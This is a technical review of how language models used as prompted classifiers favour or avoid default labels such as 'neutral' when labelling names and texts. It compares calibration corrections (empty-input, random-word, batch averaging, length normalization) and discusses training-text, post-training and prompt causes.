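Both models did best on the neutral label in the English texts and worst on it in the Chinese conversations. In the conversations, 620 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors involved the neutral label, and the other 35 confused support with opposition. For Claude Sonnet 5, 609 of 710 errors involved the neutral label.

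These figures can be used to work out whether a model used "neutral" too often or too rarely. If a model makes E errors involving "neutral" and labels T neutral items correctly, its F1 for that label is 2T / (2T + E). For GPT-5.6, E is 620, which makes T 440. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the study also tested, E is 803 and T is 742.

The sum 2T + E is also the number of times the model answered "neutral" plus the number of items that really were neutral. It comes to 1,500 for GPT-5.6 and 2,287 for DeepSeek. Both models labelled the same items, so DeepSeek must have answered "neutral" 787 more times than GPT-5.6.

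DeepSeek correctly labelled 742 items as neutral, so at least that many were truly neutral. There were at most 1,060, because GPT-5.6 gave the label at least 440 times. DeepSeek gave it between 1,227 and 1,545 times, which is too often even if 1,060 items were neutral. GPT-5.6 gave it between 440 and 758 times, which is probably too rarely, though possibly about right. GPT-5.6's neutral recall was between 42% and 59%, while DeepSeek's was at least 70%.

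Both models had been told to label text as neutral if it was too ambiguous to classify, so a fallback rule doesn't guarantee that a model will overuse the fallback label. Part of the difference may be due to batch size, since DeepSeek received one item at a time and GPT-5.6 received up to 100.

Models can also underuse the neutral label when they predict people's opinions. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model to imitate each of 21 respondents to a US election survey. The models then answered "Yes", "No" or "Neutral" to questions they had not seen. Recall was lowest for "Neutral". With one method, accuracy rose from 59% to 71% when the researchers left the neutral answers out of the test.

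That result concerns trained models, and the "Neutral" label covered several kinds of answer. Berdoz and colleagues point out that a neutral survey answer can reflect uncertainty, unwillingness to commit or a wish to seem agreeable. They also converted middle options such as "about half the time" into "Neutral". A model could capture a respondent's views fairly well and still fail to predict which of their answers would be labelled "Neutral".

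A high score for "neutral" can be misleading too. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), a model called GaMS detected neutral sentiment more reliably than any other, with a precision of 85.8%, a recall of 73.9% and an F1 score of 0.79. But 287 of the 371 mentions in the sample were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have had an F1 score of 0.87.

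### When people disagree about what is neutral

How much a model appears to overuse "neutral" depends partly on whose labels it is compared with. For *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) had two people label the sentiment of Nepali sentences from tweets without seeing each other's answers. Of the 4,943 sentences to which both gave a sentiment, one person labelled 29.5% "neutral" and the other 45.0%. They chose opposite sentiments for only 2.4%.

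The second person's labels have a bias ratio of 1.53 for "neutral" when measured against the first person's, slightly higher than Grok's 1.49 on the Bengali comments. Pramanik and colleagues don't report agreement among their human annotators, so a reader can't tell how much of the chatbots' overuse of "Neutral" is within the normal range of human disagreement. The shortage of "hateful" labels is much larger and harder to explain by such disagreement.

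Baral and colleagues kept only sentences whose sentiment both annotators agreed on. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 on a test set of these sentences without any training examples, which is good evidence that current models can label clear cases in Nepali. It is weak evidence about default labels, because the filter removed 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed, mostly about whether a sentence was neutral.

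When a model mislabels neutral posts, the direction of the errors matters, as it does for neutral names. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) reports that a trained model correctly labelled 156 of 230 neutral messages. It labelled 51 of the other 74 (69%) as pro-Palestine. This percentage is the equivalent of the one-gender share for names. In a large collection, such errors would make one side look more popular than it is.

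### A judge that overlooks "they"

Researchers also use prompted classifiers to grade other models, and a default label in the grader can distort the results. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents 640 short English texts for testing whether models add or change a person's gender when rewriting. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often used "he" or "she" where the original had "they" or no pronoun. When the name or job was ambiguous, they chose masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones.

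Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged whether each rewritten text used masculine, feminine or neutral ("they") pronouns for the main person, or no pronouns. The researchers compared its labels with human labels. The bias ratios in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Masculine | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
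| Neutral | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.70 |

When the judge answered "neutral", it was usually right, but it missed a third of the neutral cases. It answered "none" about 1.7 times as often as the human annotators did, and more than half of those answers were wrong.

Kotek and colleagues attribute the poor result for "none" to a second person mentioned in many of these texts, whose pronouns could confuse the judge. That would make the judge report a pronoun when the main person had none, which lowers recall. But the weak figure is precision, which falls when the judge answers "none" although the main person has a pronoun, so the second person can't be the main reason. The researchers checked all of the judge's labels by hand, so its default should not have affected their findings, but a study that relied on the judge alone would have undercounted the texts that use "they".

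## Measuring a model's preference for a label with an empty input

When a model labels a name, the probability it gives each label depends on what the name suggests and on the model's label preference, which is how far it leans towards that label whatever the name is. Since 2021, researchers have measured this preference by running the usual prompt with nothing informative in the input field, then correcting the model's answers for any preference they find. The correction can remove a default label, but it can also make one worse, because an input that looks empty may itself point to a label.

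### How a slight lead becomes a default

Suppose a model given an empty input assigns 55% to "female" and 45% to "male". The log of their ratio, log(0.55/0.45), is about 0.2. A name adds evidence to this figure, positive if it suggests a woman and negative if it suggests a man, and the model answers "female" whenever the total is above zero. The evidence from a name like Emma might be 3 or 4, so the initial 0.2 doesn't change the answer. A neutral name adds close to zero, so the initial 0.2 often decides the answer.

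The same small preference can produce an almost total default or a barely visible one, depending on how much the evidence varies from one neutral name to the next. If the evidence follows a bell curve centred on zero, the model labels 98% of the neutral names female when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 58% when it is 1.

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) also uses a 55/45 split to show how a slight lead can turn into a large skew. The study tested ten models on 279 tasks with two measures. The first is how far the average label probabilities are from an even split. The second is how unevenly the model performs across classes, calculated as the spread of the recalls divided by overall accuracy. With two worked examples or none in the prompt, the second measure was 0.6 or more for the Llama 2 models. For two classes of equal size, 0.6 corresponds to recalls of 80% and 20%.

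Training the models to follow instructions made their recalls more even but often moved their average probabilities further from an even split. Anyone who looks only at average probabilities can therefore misjudge how skewed the labels are.

### Three effects in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's label preference to three effects. The first two come from worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured the label most of the examples had (majority-label bias) and the labels that came last (recency bias). When a small version of GPT-3 saw three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

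The third effect, common-token bias, can occur without examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured label words that are common in ordinary text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the correlation between a label word's frequency in text and how often GPT-3 used it was 0.67. A name classifier could have this bias if "female" and "male" are more likely continuations than "neutral".

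Newer models do not follow these rules reliably. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters. Two write text from left to right, as GPT-3 does, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes. Guo and Yuan used the same film reviews and worked examples throughout, changing only the two words that stood for "positive" and "negative". With eight balanced examples, all five models used "strong" and "weak" about equally often, but when the words were "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" for at least 99% of the reviews.

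Word frequency was a poor predictor of which label a model preferred. In 7 of the 14 cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model preferred the more common word. When the examples alternated between labels, some models were biased against the last label, the opposite of recency bias.

### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple correction, called contextual calibration. They replaced the text to be labelled with "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. With one prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive, although it should have had no reason to favour either label. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

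corrected score of a label = P(label | input) / P(label | empty input)

The label with the highest score becomes the answer. Rescaling the scores so that they add up to 1 makes them easier to read and does not change which is highest.

Here is an invented example with three labels.

| | Female | Male | Neutral | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| Riley, original | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Female |
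| Riley, after dividing | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.33 | |
| Riley, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.41 | Neutral |
| Emma, original | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Female |
| Emma, rescaled | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Female |

Before the correction, the model labels Riley female. But it gives "female" a probability of 0.44 for Riley and 0.50 for no name, so the name lowers the probability of "female". The name raises "neutral" from 0.15 to 0.20, the largest relative increase of the three labels, and "neutral" becomes Riley's label after the correction. Emma is still labeled female because the evidence from her name far outweighs the model's preference.

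The gains on real tasks varied widely. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% at classifying news topics but stayed at 57.8% at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 77.5% with "abc". Zhao and colleagues usually averaged the probabilities for three inputs ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string), which gave 79.0%. The best single input was "the man", at 79.4%. It may be harmless for film reviews, but it would be a bad baseline for a gender classifier because "man" is itself gendered.

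### Inputs that only look empty

An empty input can also miss a preference that appears only with a particular kind of text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed this with tweets that GPT-J had to label "hate" or "neutral". The model had no preference when it was given random English words. When the random words came from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. The tweets were split almost evenly between the two classes, so random words from them should not favour either label so strongly.

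Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore builds its baseline from random words in the data. Each random text is as long as the average input, and the baseline is the mean over M of these texts, with M = 20 in their experiments:

baseline(label) = (1/M) × [P(label | random text 1) + … + P(label | random text M)]

The correction then divides the model's probability for each label by this baseline, as before. On three tweet tasks without worked examples, GPT-J's average macro-F1 (out of 100) was 56.0 with no correction, 30.9 with the "N/A" correction, and 65.9 with the correction based on random words from the tweets.

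Tasks that compare two texts cause a different problem. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) used QNLI, a test in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both fields contain "N/A", the two texts match, which can push the model toward "yes". Dividing by this baseline then lowers the score for "yes" to correct a preference the model may not have. The correction cut the accuracy of a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%.

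In a name classifier, "N/A" may make the model favor "neutral", since a form might use it where gender doesn't apply. The correction would then make the model less likely to label real names "neutral", worsening the skew it was meant to remove. None of these experiments tested that, so comparing several empty inputs makes sense before relying on one.

The baseline must also be measured with the same prompt that produces the labels. With no worked examples, one of Guo and Yuan's diffusion models leaned towards "safe" over "unsafe". With four or more examples, it answered "unsafe" every time in all 51 settings they tried. A baseline measured without the examples would have shown the opposite preference.

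Researchers usually classify names with models trained to follow instructions, and these models need particular care. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration made label bias substantially worse in the instruction-trained Llama 2 models.

### Using the average over real inputs

Zhou and colleagues avoid empty inputs altogether. Their method, batch calibration, takes the average score of each label over the actual items and subtracts it:

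corrected score of a label = log P(label | input) − average of log P(label) over the batch

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. The method needs no correct labels, and about ten items were enough for a good estimate in the tests. The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of PaLM 2, with one worked example per class.

| Correction | Smaller model, QNLI | Smaller model, 13 tasks | Larger model, QNLI | Larger model, 13 tasks |
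|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| "N/A" | 56.9 | 62.4 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Random words from the data | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch average | 82.5 | 74.4 | 87.9 | 81.1 |

The "N/A" correction hurt the smaller model on average but helped the larger one, even on QNLI. Batch calibration gave the highest average for both models.

For first names, the random-word and batch methods are almost the same. The average input is one name long, so a "random text" of average length is a single name from the list. Averaging over 20 of these texts gives roughly the batch average for 20 names, except that one method averages probabilities and the other averages their logarithms.

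The batch average also did better in Guo and Yuan's newer test, which covered 45 cases in which a model gave at least 80% of its answers to one of two labels. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them, while batch calibration brought all 45 back to a reasonable balance and restored accuracy in 36. In a follow-up with four labels, contextual calibration repaired 49 of 894 skewed cases and batch calibration repaired 824.

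The 45 out of 45 result is weak evidence, because each class made up half of the test items and subtracting the average from a set of scores usually leaves about half of them above zero. The 36 cases with restored accuracy are stronger evidence, because they show that the model's probabilities still separated the two classes and that a constant bias toward one label was hiding the difference.

In the other nine cases, the corrected scores contained no useful information about the input. Likewise, if a model gave Riley and Emma the same three probabilities, both names would still get the same label after any constant correction.

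### Labels of different lengths

These formulas treat a label as a single unit, but models process text in pieces called tokens, and some labels contain several. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every extra token multiplies this product by a number below one, which puts labels with more tokens at a disadvantage.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, correct for this by taking the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens:

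normalized P(label) = P(label)^(1/n)

Suppose a one-token label has a probability of 0.20, and a two-token label has token probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90. The two-token label's total probability is 0.09, so it ranks below the one-token label. Normalizing for length raises its score to √0.09 = 0.30, which ranks it first. This may overcorrect, since the second token was nearly certain once the first had appeared. The researchers therefore also divide each label's normalized score by that label's normalized score for an empty input.

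Neither step helped much alone. With five worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an average macro-F1 over eight datasets of 54.2 using raw probabilities, 54.7 with normalization only and 63.5 with both steps. Dividing by the empty-input probability without normalizing cut the average to 15.4, with scores near zero on some datasets. Long labels have tiny probabilities for an empty input, so dividing by those probabilities makes their scores enormous.

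The gains came mainly from tasks with many labels, most of which did not appear in the prompt. On a news task with four labels, all of them in the examples, the full method lowered macro-F1 from 83.8 to 78.0. A name classifier is closer to the news task because it has three or four labels and the prompt usually lists them all.

Label length also can't explain every default. Guo and Yuan tried length-normalized scoring on 15 skewed cases, and it fixed none of them. When they tested "new" and "old", which are one token each in all five models, four of the models still answered "old" nearly all the time.

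### How rarely models choose "nonbinary"

*Gender Trouble in Language Models*, an Oxford audit by Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), shows that a rare label word can start with a much lower probability than a common one. The researchers gave 16 open models, from 60 million to 71 billion parameters, sentence openings that covered ten sex characteristics, such as "The person who has testosterone is". They compared the probabilities of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". In every model and every sentence, the most probable of the seven was "a man" or "a woman".

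Hafner and colleagues also measured the probability of 47 unrelated nouns, including "windscreen" and "courthouse", in the same position. In T5-3B, a Google model with about three billion parameters, all five other gender terms were consistently less probable than the typical noun. The researchers suggest that some models fail to recognize these words as identities at all.

This is consistent with the idea that models give uncommon label words a lower probability whatever the input, but other factors could also contribute. Most people with any of these sex characteristics are men or women, so even an ideal model would rank those two endings first. The audit also added up the log probabilities of a word's tokens without adjusting for length, which tends to lower the scores of words with more tokens, and "nonbinary" can take three. The unrelated nouns were long words too, so the comparison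 with them is somewhat fairer.

"Nonbinary" also differs in meaning from "neutral", because it describes a person rather than how a name is used. The audit didn't test "neutral", which is a common English word. The results are a good reason to measure a model's preference for each label word before using it, but they don't show how often a model will call Riley neutral.

### When the labels should not be equally likely

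All these corrections assume that a model given no information should assign every label the same probability. This assumption is reasonable for a test set with equal numbers of male, female and neutral names, such as the main one in the 2024 study.

The assumption does not hold for the earlier list of 475 male, 475 female and 50 neutral names. If the model's probabilities are its preference multiplied by the evidence from the name, we can account for the mix by multiplying each corrected score by the true share of that label. Riley's scores of 0.27 for female, 0.32 for male and 0.41 for neutral then become 0.43, 0.50 and 0.07, so the best answer is now "male". Riley's corrected score for "neutral" was only 1.3 times the score for "male", while male names on this list are 9.5 times as common as neutral ones.

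So the correction changed Riley's label to "neutral" partly because it assumed that a third of all names are neutral. That assumption is suitable for finding possible neutral names to check by hand, but it would make a count of neutral names too high.

Dividing by batch averages has the same weakness, even when the model has no unwarranted preference. Suppose the model's average probabilities on this list are 0.475 for female, 0.475 for male and 0.05 for neutral, which match the true shares exactly. It gives one name probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. Dividing these by the averages produces 1.26, 0.67 and 1.60, so the name gets the label "neutral" despite having only an 8% chance of being neutral.

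One remedy is to remove only part of the preference. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that divides by the batch average raised to a power α:

corrected score of a label = P(label | input) / (average P(label))^α

An α of 0 applies no correction, and an α of 1 applies the full correction. The system uses 0.75, which its developers chose by comparing results with correct labels for 230 combinations of model and question. At that setting, the name in the last example would stay female, but a name with probabilities of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12 would still become neutral. According to the report, even this partial correction lowers accuracy when some labels are much more common than others.

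Zhou and colleagues also tried adjusting the strength of the correction, which they set using a sample with correct labels. This raised average accuracy for the smaller PaLM 2 model from 74.3% to 75.3%, with a gain of almost nine points on one task and small losses on several others. Anyone who has such a sample for names can check whether the correction produces "neutral" too often.

### Models that do not give label probabilities

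Many hosted models return only text, so users can't apply these formulas directly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that services that do return probabilities often give them only for the 20 most likely tokens. This limit rules out their method for tasks with dozens of labels, but it is less of a problem for names, since "male", "female" and "neutral" will often all be among the top 20.

For closed models, *RBCorr* (2026) suggests estimating the preference by sampling answers at high temperature, but cautions that this may be less precise. At temperature zero, the model in the Riley example would answer "female" to the empty input every time, which hides how close the labels are. At temperature one, it would answer "female" about 50 times in 100, "male" 35 times and "neutral" 15 times. Temperatures above one make the shares more even than the model's probabilities, so they understate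 its preference.

Sampling error can easily change the result when the sample is small. With 100 answers, the standard error for "neutral" is about 3.6 percentage points. If a sample happened by chance to contain 46 "female", 32 "male" and 22 "neutral" answers, the correction would label Riley male. The user must also estimate the probabilities for Riley and every other name on the list, by repeating the question many times for each one.

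The model may not answer an empty input with one of the labels. In 47 of 50 tests without worked examples, at least 98% of the answers that Guo and Yuan collected contained neither permitted label, even though the inputs were real sentences. Their prompt didn't list the labels, so a prompt for classifying names should work better if it lists them. The user still has to count the unusable answers, because a preference estimated from only a few usable answers may not describe how the model treats real names.

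## What the cases say about the causes

Running a prompt with an empty input shows which label a model favours, but not why. There are five main explanations. Training text may pair nearly every name with "he" or "she". The model may favour a particular label word regardless of the name. Later training may have rewarded typical or safe answers. The instructions may set the threshold for "neutral" or "unknown" too high or too low. Or the reference labels may be wrong, if a name is labelled neutral when most readers would not consider it so. Several of these can be true of the same model, since each accounts for a different part of the pattern.

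### Names and pronouns in training text

A passage about Riley usually has "he" or "she" throughout, and hardly any text describes Riley as a neutral name. A model trained to continue such text constantly has to predict a gender for Riley and almost never the answer "neutral". This would explain the missing "neutral" answers without assuming any bias towards one gender.

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) reports the number of documents containing each pronoun in three large text collections used to train language models. The counts are in millions.

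| Collection | "He" | "She" | "They" | "He" per "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 552.7 | 348.0 | 769.3 | 1.6 |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| The Pile | 161.9 | 68.0 | 180.4 | 2.4 |

The high counts for "they" are weak evidence of how often writers use it for one named person, because the word was plural in the top search results.

The paper's experiment suggests that models don't have a male default, even though "he" outnumbers "she" in all three collections. The researchers gave 19 models, all now old, sentences that stated a person's pronouns and left a later pronoun blank. The models had to fill the blank from 11 sets of pronouns. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

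| Names | Stated "she" | Stated "he" | Stated "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 91.4 | 34.7 | 27.3 |
| Male | 44.2 | 92.1 | 28.3 |
| Unisex | 81.9 | 83.3 | 38.3 |

With clearly gendered names, the name often overrode the stated pronoun. With unisex names, the models did about equally well on "he" and "she", so the surplus of "he" in the text didn't carry over to these names. (An average over 19 models could still hide opposite leans in individual ones.)

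The shortage of singular "they" isn't decisive either. In the OPT family of models, accuracy on "they" rose from 21.2% at 350 million parameters to 94.2% at 6.7 billion. But this accuracy is a recall figure, measured only on people whose stated pronoun is "they", so the larger model may have picked "they" for many people whatever their stated pronouns.

*Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reverses the task, giving a model a name and a pronoun and asking for the person's gender. In one of its examples, the pronoun indicates a non-binary person, but the model answers "male", apparently because of the name.

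This evidence supports a link between particular names and particular pronouns. It doesn't establish that the link causes default labels, because Hossain and colleagues counted pronouns across whole documents rather than next to particular names. A direct test would be to train a model on text with altered name–pronoun pairs and see whether its labels change.

### A model can register ambiguity and still pick a gender

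If training text teaches a model how often Riley is "he" and how often "she", the model should have some record of how ambiguous the name is. An, Baumler and colleagues looked for such a record in four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, 2025). They asked each model whether each of 470 first names was male or female, then compared the probabilities of those two words. The probability of "female" rose with the share of girls among US babies given the name, with a correlation of 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Mistral 7B.

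The researchers also examined the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use internally to represent words. They used nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in which embeddings differ by gender, then measured how far each name lay along it. These positions also correlated with the birth records, though less strongly (0.65 for Llama and 0.40 for Mistral).

A correlation of 0.87 is weaker evidence than it looks that a model distinguishes degrees of ambiguity in names. An and colleagues sorted the names into ten groups by their share of girls and spaced the groups evenly. Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0 for every name in the lower five groups and 1 for every name in the upper five. If the groups are equally large, the correlation is still 0.87, although the model treats no name as ambiguous. The actual sample had few ambiguous names,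 so the same model's correlation would be higher there.

Their experiment with occupations is more convincing. Adding "Jody is a nurse" or "Jody is a comedian" before the question moved the answer towards the gender more common in that job. In every model except OLMo, the answer moved less for strongly male and female names than for ambiguous ones. If a model treated Jody as simply a woman's name, the occupation should have moved its answer no more for Jody than for Emily. A plot in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* supports the same conclusion. In a Google embedding model, men's and women's names form separate groups while neutral names scatter, but the paper gives no measurement to accompany the plot.

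How can a model register that a name is ambiguous and still never answer "neutral"? An and colleagues compared only two words, so their measure ignores the probability of "neutral" altogether. Take two invented models:

| Model | Female | Male | Neutral | "Female" as a share of male and female | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.51 | Female |
| B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.51 | Neutral |

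Both models rate the name as almost evenly split between women and men, but only model B connects an even split with the word "neutral". Text that pairs names with pronouns teaches a model the split but not its connection to that word.

It also doesn't explain why one gender gets most of the neutral names. A model with accurate shares would give each name its majority gender, so a balanced list of neutral names would come out about half male and half female. Something else has to bias the labels toward one gender, and the bias can be modest. Suppose a model's probabilities match the birth records exactly, and we then triple its odds of "female" for every name. Across names spread evenly from 0% to 100% girls, its probabilities still correlate at 0.96 with the records. But the model now labels a name female whenever more than 25% of its bearers are girls. If the neutral names are spread evenly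 between 10% and 90% girls, it labels 81% of them female.

### A preference for one label word

A preference for a label word could cause that push. The calibration experiments in the previous section show that such preferences can outweigh the input. For instance, when Guo and Yuan changed only the pair of label words, the answers went from balanced to nearly all the same.

Newer models favour some answers even when there is nothing to label. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models favoured option C when all four options were empty. When the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", models tended to choose "Maybe". The result with empty options can only come from the letter or its position, but a model may have learned to use "Maybe" as a safe answer because of its meaning.

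A label preference might also explain why Gemini labelled far more of the majority-female names than of the majority-male ones in the Chinese names study. If "female" starts with a higher probability than "male", less evidence is needed to choose "female" over "Unknown" than to choose "male" over it. But pinyin spellings may just identify women's names more clearly. Nobody has run the empty-input test, which could help separate these explanations.

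Unlike the others, this explanation mostly restates what the empty-input test measures. It doesn't explain where a model's preference for "female" comes from. The word's frequency in ordinary text predicts such preferences poorly, which leaves training after the model has learned from text as the remaining possible source.

### Training that rewards the typical answer

Developers train a base model to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this second stage, called post-training, narrows a model's answers because human raters prefer familiar text.

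They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, the raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. To describe the effect, *Verbalized Sampling* splits the reward for an answer into its real usefulness and a bonus for being typical:

reward = usefulness + α × log(base probability)

The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference for typical text.

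Tuning then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution to that problem is known to be

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the reward turns the typicality bonus into a power of the base probability:

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

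If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Tuning then raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two labels at 55% and 45%, the odds of 55/45 = 1.22 become 1.22^γ. At γ = 5 the odds are 2.73, which gives the more likely label a probability of 73%. At γ = 10 they are 7.44, which gives it 88%.

With three labels, the least likely one almost disappears. The second set of rows below uses the invented probabilities for a neutral name from the start of the report.

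| Label | Base model | Power 5 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, of two labels | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| Male, of two labels | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| Female, of three labels | 40% | 62% | 79% |
| Male, of three labels | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| Neutral, of three labels | 25% | 6% | 0.7% |

With an α of 0.57, power 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.14 and power 10 to about 0.06. These conversions are rough because the α comes from a fit to full-length answers, not one-word labels.

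Sharpening can help explain default labels only when the user samples answers with some randomness. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the most likely label stays the most likely. At temperature zero, a model that gives one label a 55% probability already answers with that label every time, so sharpening changes none of its answers.

Sharpening alone can't have made "neutral" the default for Llama 2 either, unless "neutral" was already ahead in the base model. The usefulness term could have. If raters consider "neutral" the more considerate answer and give it an extra reward of 0.3, then with a β of 0.1 its odds against each other label rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. This formula expresses the mechanism that You and colleagues suggested for Llama 2. But it can produce either default, depending on which answer raters preferred, so it explains little until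 someone measures their preferences.

*Verbalized Sampling*, listed as a poster at ICML 2026, studied creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and similar tasks, but not name labels.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that the argument extends to labels. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging. Choosing a label from a list is arguably closer to judging than to writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that training on example answers can correct either too little or too much variety. It does agree that training on people's preferences reduces variety.

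### Base models and their tuned versions

The most direct test of post-training compares a base model with its tuned version on the same ambiguous inputs. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) does this with translation. The English phrase "the housekeeper" doesn't specify a gender, but Italian, Spanish, French and German usually require one. The researchers took 1,582 pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with a neutral form such as "they" to see which gender the models chose without a cue. The table shows the percentage of masculine choices.

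| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | 85.8 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| TowerInstruct (tuned Llama 2) | 76.3 | 77.7 | 73.3 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 (base) | 85.7 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| GemmaX2 (tuned Gemma 2) | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 69.1 |
| TowerPlus (tuned Gemma 2) | 89.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.4 |

Both base models already had a strong masculine default, so this tuning didn't create it. The default moved in opposite directions in two tuned versions of Gemma 2, so knowing that a model was post-trained isn't enough to predict how its default will change.

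TowerPlus also shows that a model can use evidence well and still have a default. When the sentence contained "he" or "she", it got both versions of a pair right 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the language, compared with 10% to 24% for its base model. When the cue was missing, it had the strongest masculine default of the five.

Manna and colleagues then switched off up to 20 of the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that responded most to the pronoun. The tuned models became much worse at producing feminine forms, while masculine forms were largely unaffected. They interpret this as a masculine default that the word "she" has to override.

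The comparison is limited evidence about names. The tuning was mainly for translation, and the base models also received a differently formatted prompt, so tuning wasn't the only thing that changed. These languages traditionally use masculine forms for people of unknown gender, so some of the masculine default is ordinary grammar. Translation also has no easy equivalent of the label "neutral", so the base Llama 2's masculine lean doesn't show that human feedback later taught the chat version to answer "neutral".

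*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also compared base and tuned models, measuring how expert their answers were when the prompt described a person's demographic group and occupation. Tuning generally made the answers more expert but left the ranking of the groups much the same. Reif and Schwartz's work is closer to the problem of labels. They found that instruction training made recall more even across classes but often made average label probabilities less even. No published study seems to have given neutral first names to the base and tuned versions of one model and compared the labels.

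### Instructions that move the threshold

Experiments have tested the effect of instructions better than the effect of training, because changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model. In the Chinese names study, Haiku labelled far more names when only the prompt changed, so the prompt must have caused the difference.

Pipal and colleagues found that wording can also suppress labels. When they asked about race, one version of the prompt led to refusals for 99% of the names. They also varied how much information Haiku received about North Carolina voters:

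| Information given | Share of voters labelled |
|---|---|
| Full name | 53.8% |
| Surname only | 28.8% |
| First name only | 9.9% |
| Full name and county of residence | 31.1% |

Accuracy among the labelled voters stayed near 90% with full names, surnames or first names alone. This fits a fixed confidence threshold, under which less information should lead to fewer labels of about the same quality. But adding the county makes a name more informative about race, so a model using such a threshold should label more voters, and Haiku labelled far fewer. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

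A missing label can reflect caution about the request as well as doubt about the answer. In the main race test, explicit refusals contributed 21 percentage points to Haiku's missing-label rate, and "Unknown" answers contributed 29. Among Black voters, the refusals involved younger people and the "Unknown" answers involved older ones, which suggests two separate causes. Race is a more sensitive topic than the gender of a name, so caution probably matters less for gender labels.

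Instructions can also shift which gender a model chooses. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) separately varied whether the prompt in a pronoun test brought up gender and whether it included an instruction. Both changed which pronouns the models chose. Bringing up gender had the larger effect for most models, but the instruction did for Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that asks for the gender of a name necessarily brings up gender, so some of the default it measures may come from the question.

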